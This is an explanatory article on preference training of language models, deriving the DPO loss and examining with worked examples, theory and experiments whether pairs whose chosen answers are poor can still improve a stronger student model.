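# Preference training on poor answers: when it is enough that the chosen answer beats the rejected one

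## Preference pairs and the two kinds of noise in them

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. A developer takes a model that can already answer questions, shows it two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the model's weights so that it favours that answer. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair. The answer marked as better is called the chosen answer, and the other is called the rejected answer. These labels only rank the two answers relative to each other, so a chosen answer can still be bad.

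In one example prompt, a shop sells pens at three for £2, and the task is to find the cost of twelve pens and the change from £10. One answer correctly works out that four sets of three cost £8, but then gives the change as £3. The other multiplies twelve by £2, gets £24 and concludes that £10 is not enough. Both are wrong, but a rater who has to pick one will pick the first, because its only mistake is in the final subtraction. If the model in training, the student, would have answered correctly (£8, with £2 change), what should it learn from this pair?

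If the student learns to write like the chosen answer, it gets worse at subtraction, but if it learns what separates the chosen answer from the rejected one, it learns to group the pens before multiplying, a sound step that might also help on harder questions. In a weak pair like this one, the chosen answer is better than the rejected one but no better than the student's own. Whether weak pairs help or harm depends first on how the training method uses them.

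### Imitation, reward models and DPO

The simplest method is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer trains the model to reproduce given answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

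Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its answer in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, generates $y$ given $x$. The loss is low when the student assigns high probability to every answer in the data. SFT on the £8 answer would teach the student the faulty subtraction along with the rest of the answer.

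Learning from comparisons needs some rule that connects "this one is better" to quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

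When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same chances as scores of 101 and 100.

The older way to use this rule is to train a separate scoring model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them by SFT, with about 13,000 training prompts. Contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a single answer and returns a score. Bradley-Terry gives the training loss for each pair as $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where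 $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. In the last step, the student wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the student towards answers with high scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A student that chases a learned score without restraint drifts into text that the reward model never had to judge. The reinforcement learning objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

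$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the student frozen before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the positive number $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving.

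Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They start from a known result: the best solution to the objective above gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then divided by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

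so an answer's score is readable from how much more probable the answer has become. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). Write $\rho_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of an answer's probability under the student to its probability under the reference model. The loss is then

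$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log\rho_\theta(y_c)-\log\rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over a set of preference pairs, and the other symbols keep their meaning. Before the first training step, the student and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal one and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$ (about 0.69), regardless of its answers. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the reference model. The larger $\beta$ is, the smaller the shift needed to lower the loss, and the closer the student stays to where it began. No term in the formula measures how good the chosen answer is by itself.

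Imitation can come back in at one point, when the reference model is chosen. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that wrote the answers as the reference model when they have it. Otherwise, they first make a reference model by fitting the chosen answers, which is SFT on poor answers if the chosen answers are poor.

### Four faults under one name

People who work with preference pairs often call them noisy, but they don't all mean the same thing. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, use the word because the answer they mark as chosen is sometimes the worse of the two. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, also apply it to pairs with no clear winner. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, extend it to properties such as formatting, which can differ between two answers without either being more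 correct. A dataset whose answers are simply bad is also noisy in a loose sense. The pen question can illustrate all four problems.

The pair already described, with £8 and £3 change preferred to £24, has a poor chosen answer but is in the right order. The label is true, but the chosen answer's absolute quality is low. Absolute quality means how good an answer is by itself, judged against what the student can already write.

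A flipped pair contains the same two answers with the label reversed, so £24 is the chosen answer. Training on it pushes the student towards multiplying by the wrong number.

The quality gap, which some papers call the delta, is how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. It is about zero when both answers find the £8 but then get the change wrong, one giving £3 and the other £1. Any label on such a pair is arbitrary. Cho and colleagues call this a tie, and they also count two similarly good answers as a tie.

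Finally, the gap can lie in an irrelevant feature. Both answers make the same mistake by the same steps, but the rater prefers the one that puts the steps in a bulleted list with the figures in bold. Curci and colleagues separate features that a model should learn to prefer, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, from spurious ones it should stay indifferent to, such as formatting, length and style. A spurious feature that predicts which answer was chosen across a whole dataset is a shortcut feature, because a student can use it to fit the labels without getting better at the task. Shortcut features often accompany a real gap in quality. When Curci and colleagues paired answers from Qwen3-4B with answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the larger model's answer was longer in about 82% of pairs.

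A poor chosen answer is noise in the answers, while the other three faults are noise in the comparison. The two kinds need different repairs. Reversing the label fixes a flipped pair but ruins a weak one. A filter that discards every pair with a bad chosen answer removes weak pairs but keeps flipped pairs made of two decent answers. Cho and colleagues separate the two kinds of noise by sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied according to the direction of the preference. A pair of bad answers counts as clean if the chosen one is less bad.

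### Where pairs come from, and why so many chosen answers are poor

Preference pairs originally came from human raters. In the InstructGPT work, contractors ranked outputs from the team's own models, mostly the SFT model. (Answers that the student writes during or just before training are called on-policy data.) The top-ranked answer is only the best of a handful of samples, so if the model cannot do a problem, even that answer fails. Raters also disagree with one another, which is one way that flipped pairs arise.

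A second source is a judge, a language model that scores or ranks answers. Seventeen months after the release of ChatGPT, Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* described most of the popular open datasets as this type, in which a model such as GPT-4 rates other models' outputs as winner or loser. A judge, too, can only pick from the answers that the generating models wrote. These datasets also become outdated, because an answer that beat its rivals when the dataset was built may be much worse than what a newer student model writes. Geng and colleagues, for example, filtered UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of this type, down to pairs whose chosen answers all came from models weaker than the Llama 3 models they wanted to train. Judges also introduce the other kind of noise, since GPT-4 is known to favour answers of certain lengths and answers in a style like its own.

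The third source uses no raters or judges. Geng and colleagues had a small model write every chosen answer and the next smaller model in the same family write every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is usually better. This appeals partly because it saves money. Tülu 3, the recipe they set out to simplify, needed roughly $10,000 of scoring by GPT-4o. These datasets include poor chosen answers by design, and some pairs are in the wrong order because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer.

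Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how rough the rule is in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. They checked seven such sets of pairs against known correct answers, and exactly one of the two answers was correct in only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs. They report that both answers were usually wrong in the remaining pairs. That is believable for their search questions, which come from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, because the generators score only about 16 to 26 points out of 100 on it. It is harder to believe for their school mathematics questions. The generators for those solve between 62% and 84% of the problems on the matching test, so many of the remaining pairs should consist of two correct answers. Either way, a correct-or-incorrect check finds no winner in most of the pairs. One answer may still contain better reasoning or searching than the other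 when both reach the same result, but the check does not measure that.

### Why it matters, and what exactly the claim is

Relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. Few people can write a good survey of a research field, but many more can tell which of two drafts misreports the papers it cites. Geng and colleagues say that strong training data runs out because some answers cost too much to produce and some tasks exceed what any human expert can do. If weak pairs improve a student, a developer can keep training it after running out of answers better than its own. Geng and colleagues suggest that this might one day help to train models beyond human level from comparisons of human-level work, but they don't test the idea.

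Someone who cannot solve a problem may also misjudge which of two attempts is closer, so tasks with the fewest good answers are likely to produce more flipped pairs too. Evidence that students tolerate poor chosen answers does not show that they would also tolerate these wrong labels.

The claim has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that poor chosen answers can help. Geng and colleagues state this precisely as the delta learning hypothesis: in some natural preference pairs, the chosen answer is no better than what the student can already produce, so SFT on it would hurt or at best do nothing, yet preference training on the pair makes the student better than that answer. They report experiments that support it. Because the hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, a few solid successes are enough to establish it.

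The strong form of the claim is that a chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, however bad it is and whatever the gap consists of. Geng and colleagues make a weaker claim. They require the chosen answer to be better in some informative respect, and they find that it should not be much worse than what the student already writes. Pan and colleagues argue nearly the opposite of the strong claim, that the quality of the chosen answers largely decides the outcome of DPO and the rejected answers matter much less.

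A single clean counterexample would refute the strong form of the claim, and Sun and colleagues report a possible one. They took pairs from two sizes of ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to use a search engine, and marked the larger model's answers as chosen. Training on these pairs lowered the MuSiQue score of their student, Qwen3-8B, by 1.3 points. They suspect that the two ZeroSearch models were trained on material of different difficulty and so differed in ways that taught the student nothing useful. But they did not check this source against correct answers, so flipped pairs, in which the worse answer is marked as chosen, could explain part of the drop.

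## Why the training loss responds to the difference between two answers

A student can learn from the chosen answer only by comparison with the rejected one, because the DPO loss does not measure how good the chosen answer is. The gradient of the loss shows how this comparison works. It is the direction of change in the student's weights that raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

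### The DPO gradient

DPO scores an answer by how much training has changed its probability, which is the ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ in the DPO loss:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)$$

Pan and colleagues call this score the implicit reward. It starts at zero for every answer. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues showed that a training step moves the weights along

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

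The first term in the square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen answer, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. Because the same weights produce both answers, each term also affects the other answer's probability, and in practice both probabilities sometimes fall.

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is the weight of the pair. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how the student currently ranks the two answers. At the first step it is 0.5 for every pair. It falls to 0.27 when the chosen answer leads by one point of implicit reward and to 0.05 when it leads by three, so a pair that the student has learned barely changes the student further. If the student favours the rejected answer by three points, the weight is 0.95. Flipped pairs tend to end up there when most other pairs train the student in the right direction, and their weights stay high long after those of the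 other pairs have shrunk.

With $\beta=0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used, a lead of three points means that the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown by 30. The change per token (a word or piece of a word) can still be small, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. A shift of 0.1 per token adds up to 30 over 300 tokens.

### Faults that both answers share

The comparison is easiest to see in a log-linear model, which describes each answer by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, such as the number of correct steps, and turns a weighted sum of them into a probability:

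$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

$Z_\theta(x)$, the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, cancels between the two answers in the DPO loss. What remains for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot\big[\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the reference model. Only the difference between the two feature lists enters, and each training step adds a multiple of that difference to $\theta$.

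In the pen question, the chosen answer gets the cost of £8 right but gives £1 too much change. Suppose the rejected answer counts only three sets of pens, gets a cost of £6, and makes the same subtraction error, giving £5 change. Both answers group the pens and make the subtraction error, so the only feature that differs is the correct count of the sets. DPO raises the weight on that feature and does not change the weight on the error, even though the chosen answer contains it.

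The result is different if the rejected answer multiplies twelve by £2 and stops at £24. That answer never reaches the subtraction, so only the chosen answer contains the slip, and DPO pushes the student towards the slip just as it pushes the student towards grouping the pens. Within one pair, a fault cancels only if the rejected answer has it too. Over a whole dataset, the pushes add up, so the fault doesn't have to cancel within every pair. It roughly cancels overall if it appears about as often in the rejected answers as in the chosen ones.

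In a real language model, part of this cancellation is exact. If both answers open with the same mistaken sentence, its tokens contribute the same log-probabilities to both and disappear from the loss. (Geng and colleagues divide each answer's log-probability by its length, so in their version the shared opening cancels fully only when the answers are equally long.) If the same mistake appears after the first token that differs, its context is different in each answer, so its two gradients are at best similar, and how much they cancel depends on the network.

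A separate reward model learns from differences in the same way. Adding any amount $b(x)$ to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither its loss nor the best student under the penalised objective. The student is unchanged because the addition multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. A reward model trained on weak pairs therefore does not learn that the answers were bad. During reinforcement learning, it must also score the student's own answers, which may be better than any it has seen, and nothing in its training checks those scores. DPO's formula does not show this difficulty.

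### What imitation compares

SFT also contains a difference, but the rejected answer plays no part in it. For the log-linear model, an SFT step on the chosen answer moves the weights along

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)=\phi(x,y_c)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\phi(x,y)\big]$$

The second term is the average feature list of the student's own answers, so SFT moves the student towards the chosen answers. If the student makes slips in 5% of its subtractions and the chosen answers contain slips in 40% of theirs, SFT raises the student's slip rate until it also reaches 40%. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with rejected answers that also have a 40% slip rate, leaves the student's rate roughly unchanged.

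The two methods coincide when the rejected answers are the student's own, because $\phi(x,y_r)$, averaged over many pairs, is then exactly the second term of the SFT step. Pan and colleagues prove a general version for a dataset with fixed chosen answers and new rejected answers that the student writes during training. For small $\beta$, the DPO gradient is then close to the SFT gradient plus a pull towards the reference model. A developer who pairs poor chosen answers with the student's own better ones therefore trains the student to imitate poor answers, and most of those pairs are also flipped.

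### Where DPO would end

The gradient describes a single training step, but Pan and colleagues also work out where training would lead if it continued until the loss could fall no further. They assume that one generator writes the chosen answers with probabilities $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ and another independently writes the rejected ones with probabilities $\pi_l(y\mid x)$, where $w$ and $l$ stand for winning and losing. This assumption fits pairs from two models of different sizes, but not pairs labelled by a judge, because the judge sees both answers before labelling either.

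The result follows from looking at any two answers $a$ and $b$ to one prompt. The data contain $a$ preferred to $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ preferred to $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. If $m$ is the student's lead in implicit reward for $a$ over $b$, these pairs add

$$-\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)\log\sigma(m)-\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)\log\sigma(-m)$$

to the loss. This is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ equals the share of these pairs in which $a$ is the chosen answer, which means

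$$m=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

An implicit reward of $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ for every answer, plus any constant, meets this condition for all pairs at once. Setting it equal to $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and solving for the student gives Theorem 4.3 of Pan and colleagues:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

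Training multiplies the student's original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on how much more often the chosen generator produces that answer than the rejected generator does. If both produce an answer equally often, the factor is one, however good or bad the answer is.

### Two datasets with the same average chosen answer

A small example shows what this formula implies for weak pairs. A prompt has three possible answers: an excellent one worth 2 points, a mediocre one worth 1 and a poor one worth 0. The student writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. In both datasets below, the chosen answers average 1.0 point, which is less than the student's own average of 1.3, and the rejected answers average even less.

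| | Excellent | Mediocre | Poor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| **First dataset:** chosen generator | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Rejected generator | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 3.00 | 1.33 | 0.50 | |
| Student after training | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.70 |
| **Second dataset:** chosen generator | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
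| Rejected generator | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.17 | |
| Student after training | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 1.15 |

With the first dataset, the student rises from 1.3 to 1.7, well above the generator of the chosen answers, even though 16% of the pairs are flipped. SFT on the same chosen answers would have lowered it to 1.0.

With the second dataset, the student falls to about 1.15, even though the chosen generator again beats the rejected one on average and 56% of the pairs are in the right order, against 51% in the first dataset. It falls because in most of the flipped pairs, which make up 20% of the data, the chosen answer is mediocre and the rejected one is excellent. Such pairs are eight times as common as the reverse. The student learns to avoid the poor answers, but it also learns to avoid the excellent ones, which were half of what it wrote.

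So it is not enough for the chosen answers to be better on average. The formula gives an exact condition. Write $q(y)$ for the quality of an answer and $g(y)$ for its factor $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. The change in the student's mean quality is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(q,g)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]}$$

The student improves if, among the answers it already writes, the better ones tend to have larger factors. A factor that rises steadily with quality always satisfies this condition. Otherwise, whether the condition holds depends on the student. The second dataset would raise the mean of a student that starts at (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) from 0.5 to about 0.96, because few of that student's answers are excellent and it loses little when they become rarer.

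Smaller values of $\beta$ make the outcome more extreme in either direction. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range, and at 0.1 the ratio is raised to the tenth power. The ideal student would then write the excellent answer almost every time after the first dataset and the mediocre one almost every time after the second. Real training stops long before that, typically after one or two passes through the data, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

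Pan and colleagues are less optimistic about what the formula implies for weak pairs. They point out that when $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the student ends exactly at $\pi_w$, so they find it unreasonable to expect a student much better than its chosen answers. They are right about this case, but the first dataset above shows that the formula does not impose this limit in general.

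The mirror image of their case makes the point more sharply. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, study chosen answers that come from the reference model itself, so that the chosen answers are by construction no better than what the student already writes. They show that DPO can still take the student to a target $\pi^*$, provided that the rejected answers come from

$$\pi_l(y)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

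In the three-answer example, if the chosen answers all come from the student itself, drawing the rejected answers with probabilities of about (0.21, 0.28, 0.51) would move the student to (0.75, 0.20, 0.05), as the first dataset did. Won and colleagues tested the result on artificial data, using a model with one adjustable number per answer. DPO recovered the target and came closer to it than four other training objectives. But they assume a dataset large enough to cover every possible answer, and no real dataset is that large.

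### Answers missing from the data

In the first dataset the chosen generator wrote the excellent answer 30% of the time. The case for weak pairs needs more than this, because its most ambitious uses are tasks on which no generator ever writes an excellent answer. Pan and colleagues argue that DPO then has nothing to work with. According to their Theorem 4.1, if a high-quality answer never occurs in the preference data, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. (By a companion result, an answer that does occur becomes more probable if it wins more often than the student's current scores predict.)

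The theorem's proof by Pan and colleagues assumes that the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of each answer can be updated independently of every other answer, as if the student were a lookup table. Even for a lookup table, the conclusion needs a correction. Probabilities must sum to one, so when the answers in the data gain or lose probability overall, the answers missing from the data must lose or gain the same amount.

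The correction makes the objection stronger. Suppose the student again starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and in every pair the mediocre answer is chosen over the poor one. If training raises the table's entry for the mediocre answer by 2 and lowers the poor one's by 2, the probabilities become about (0.18, 0.81, 0.01). The mean falls from 1.3 to 1.17, and would approach 1.0 with further training. So weak pairs would make a lookup table worse even if every label were correct.

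A second student instead has one shared weight, $s$, as the only number that training can change. Its probabilities are the original ones times $\exp(s\cdot k)$, where $k$ is the number of correct steps in the answer (2, 1 or 0). Giving the mediocre answer the same 4-point lead over the poor one requires $s = 4$. Because $s$ also applies to both correct steps of the excellent answer, that answer's probability rises to about 99%. The first student trained on the same pairs and reached the same loss, but it has nearly stopped writing excellent answers.

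Neural networks share their weights among all answers, so Theorem 4.1 does not describe them literally. In a log-linear model, a step along $\Delta\phi=\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)$ changes the log-probability of any answer $y$, seen or unseen, in proportion to

$$\big(\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi(x,y')]\big)\cdot\Delta\phi$$

Preference training makes an unseen answer more likely if it has more of whatever separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones than the student's answers usually have. Geng and colleagues observed this when they trained a Llama model to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. The average number of headings it wrote rose from 5.9 to 81.1. No answer in the training data had more than three headings, so a lookup table cannot explain the result.

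The model in the experiment also overshot, turning nearly every word into a heading, because no pair showed where more headings stop being better. The number of headings is about the easiest feature to extrapolate. It is much less clear whether learning to prefer a mediocre proof to a poor one moves a model towards writing excellent ones. That depends on which features the network uses to tell the mediocre proof from the poor one.

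### A proof with two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues prove that weak supervision can improve a better student in a setting where shared weights do all the work. It is logistic regression, a model that sorts inputs into two classes by a weighted sum. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Its correct label is 1 if $\theta^*\cdot x\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is the ideal list of weights. A student with weights $\theta_0$ labels inputs by the same rule with its own weights, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$:

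$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\arccos\alpha_0}{\pi},\qquad \alpha_0=\cos(\theta_0,\theta^*)$$

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees and a cosine of 0.809.

For each input $x$, a teacher with weights $\theta_c$ gives the chosen answer $y_c$, and a less accurate teacher with weights $\theta_r$ gives the rejected answer $y_r$. The training loss is $-(\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x))$, which resembles DPO without the sigmoid and the reference model. The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is $(y-\sigma(\theta\cdot x))\,x$. The student's prediction $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels when the two gradients are subtracted. A training step on one pair is therefore the learning rate times $(y_c-y_r)\,x$, which is zero when the teachers agree.

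Averaging over all inputs turns these steps into a simple direction. The inputs that a teacher labels 1 lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and their average points along that teacher's weights. The average step is hence

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,v_\Delta,\qquad v_\Delta=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

so the student moves in a straight line, towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Along the ideal direction $\theta^*$, the vector $v_\Delta$ has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the teachers' cosines with $\theta^*$. That is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however inaccurate both may be.

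The rest of $v_\Delta$ is made up of the teachers' errors, which can turn the student the wrong way. Geng and colleagues work out when the useful part wins. Their Condition C1 is

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\big\langle P\tilde\theta_0,\;P v_\Delta\big\rangle>0$$

where $\tilde\theta_0$ is $\theta_0$ scaled to length one, and $P$ removes the part of a vector that lies along $\theta^*$ and leaves only the error. The first term is the useful signal. It shrinks as the student gets better, because a student close to $\theta^*$ has little left to gain. The second term is large when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error, so that training would amplify a mistake the student already makes. If $\kappa$ is positive, a short enough run of training improves the student with high probability, even with random batches of data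 in place of exact averages.

The second term is small in high dimensions. Two random directions in a plane often lie close together, but in $d$ dimensions the cosine between them is typically only about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.02 for $d=2{,}000$. If the teachers' errors are random, they are therefore almost at right angles to the student's errors.

Geng and colleagues give the example of an 80% accurate student with teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. These accuracies correspond to cosines of 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309, which give a useful signal of $0.279\times 0.345\approx 0.096$. The error term is typically about $0.59/\sqrt d$, or 0.013 in 2,000 dimensions. Their general bound guarantees that at least 90% of such teacher pairs satisfy the condition once $d$ exceeds roughly 1,600, which they state as 2,000. This bound is cautious, since a normal approximation to the error term reaches 90% at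 about 60 dimensions.

The improvement is guaranteed but small. If the errors are exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. After that, the teachers' errors grow faster than the useful signal, and with continued training the student would end at about 57%, worse than either teacher. Geng and colleagues deal with this by fixing the length of training in the theorem.

The theorem also does not show that pairs succeed where imitation fails. The same algebra applies to a student that imitates the 70% teacher alone. If training runs to the end, imitation lowers the student's accuracy to 70%. But when the teacher's error is at right angles to the student's, the student first improves to about 81.8%, more than the pairs can achieve, because a mix of two classifiers with unrelated errors can be more accurate than either. Pairs have the advantage when errors are related.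 Suppose that both teachers lean by 0.5 in the direction of the student's own error. Imitating the better teacher then harms the student from the first step, since the error term (0.238) outweighs the useful signal (0.203). The shared lean cancels in the difference between the teachers, leaving a useful signal of 0.096. Related errors are the more likely case for language models, since many of them have learned from the same web pages.

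The theorem differs most from language models in having only two possible labels, so whenever the teachers disagree, one of them is right. In the example above, if the errors are at right angles, the 70% teacher is right and the 60% teacher wrong on about 27% of inputs, and the reverse holds on 17%. On the remaining inputs they agree and the student learns nothing. Every pair the student learns from contains a correct answer, but in 39% of those pairs it is the rejected one. The theorem shows that a student can learn from a chosen teacher worse than itself, even when many pairs reject the correct answer. It has no equivalent of a pair like £8 with £3 change over £24, where both answers are wrong but the chosen one is less wrong.

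With only two labels, one can only lose the probability that the other gains, so the theorem also rules out both answers losing probability to a third. Its condition sets no lower limit on the chosen teacher, which may even be wrong more often than right as long as the other teacher is worse. In their experiments with language models, Geng and colleagues did find such a limit. They also found that a wider quality gap stops helping beyond a certain point, whereas the useful signal in the theorem keeps growing with the gap. They attribute this to language models being more complex than logistic regression. One specific difference is that the theorem draws the teachers' errors at random, while the models that write real preference pairs usually come from one family. Errors that both models make will largely cancel, but an error that only the larger model makes stays in the difference, and training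 makes it worse if the student is prone to it too.

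## Experiments in which poor chosen answers improved a better model

According to the formulas, a student can become better than the answers it learns to prefer. Several groups have tested whether this happens in real language models, using chosen answers from models weaker than the student or chosen answers that were all wrong. The idea of learning from ranked failures came earlier, from robotics and game playing.

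### Forerunners

A robot can learn from demonstrations by copying them. It can also use inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would make the demonstrations look nearly optimal and then trains the robot to collect that reward. Either way, a clumsy demonstrator produces a clumsy robot. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoided this by using only the order of the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, takes recorded attempts ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to score each state of the robot or game, and the scores of all states in an attempt add up to that attempt's total, $R_\theta$. For every pair in which attempt $b$ ranks above attempt $a$, the loss is the same as for a reward model:

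$$-\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(b)-R_\theta(a)\big)$$

A new agent then learns by trial and error to collect as much of this score as it can.

Brown and colleagues trained simulated agents to run, saved about a hundred copies of each agent during training and recorded one attempt by each copy, which gave them demonstrations of known quality. T-REX received only the worst of these attempts, in some tests just nine. It learned a score from 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets, each pair labelled by the ranking of the attempts the snippets came from. On these running tasks and on Atari games, the new agent often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration. But it started with no skill, so the demonstrations were not poor compared with its own initial performance. It also trained at length against the learned score, which a student trained by DPO on a fixed set of pairs cannot do.

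In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case with language models, using only wrong answers for training. They had Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer each question ten times, threw away the correct answers and paired up the rest. The questions came from four tasks in which one wrong answer can be measurably closer to the truth than another. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. In a puzzle with three blanks, an answer with two correct blanks is less wrong than an answer with one.

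Most runs used this measure only for checking and took their labels from GPT-4o. In one version, GPT-4o graded each wrong answer from 0 to 5, and Yao and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the largest differences in grade. GPT-4o's ranking of those pairs agreed with the measure about 71% of the time.

Training Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 such pairs at a time raised its accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the four tasks and eight ways of building the pairs. The largest gain was on shortest paths, from 14.2% to 30.3%. When all the wrong answers came from Llama 3 8B itself, accuracy on that task still reached 29.2%. The commonsense questions are a harder test, because the model already answered 66.9% of them correctly before this training and none of the chosen answers was correct. Accuracy on these questions rose in six of the eight runs, but by at most 2.9 points.

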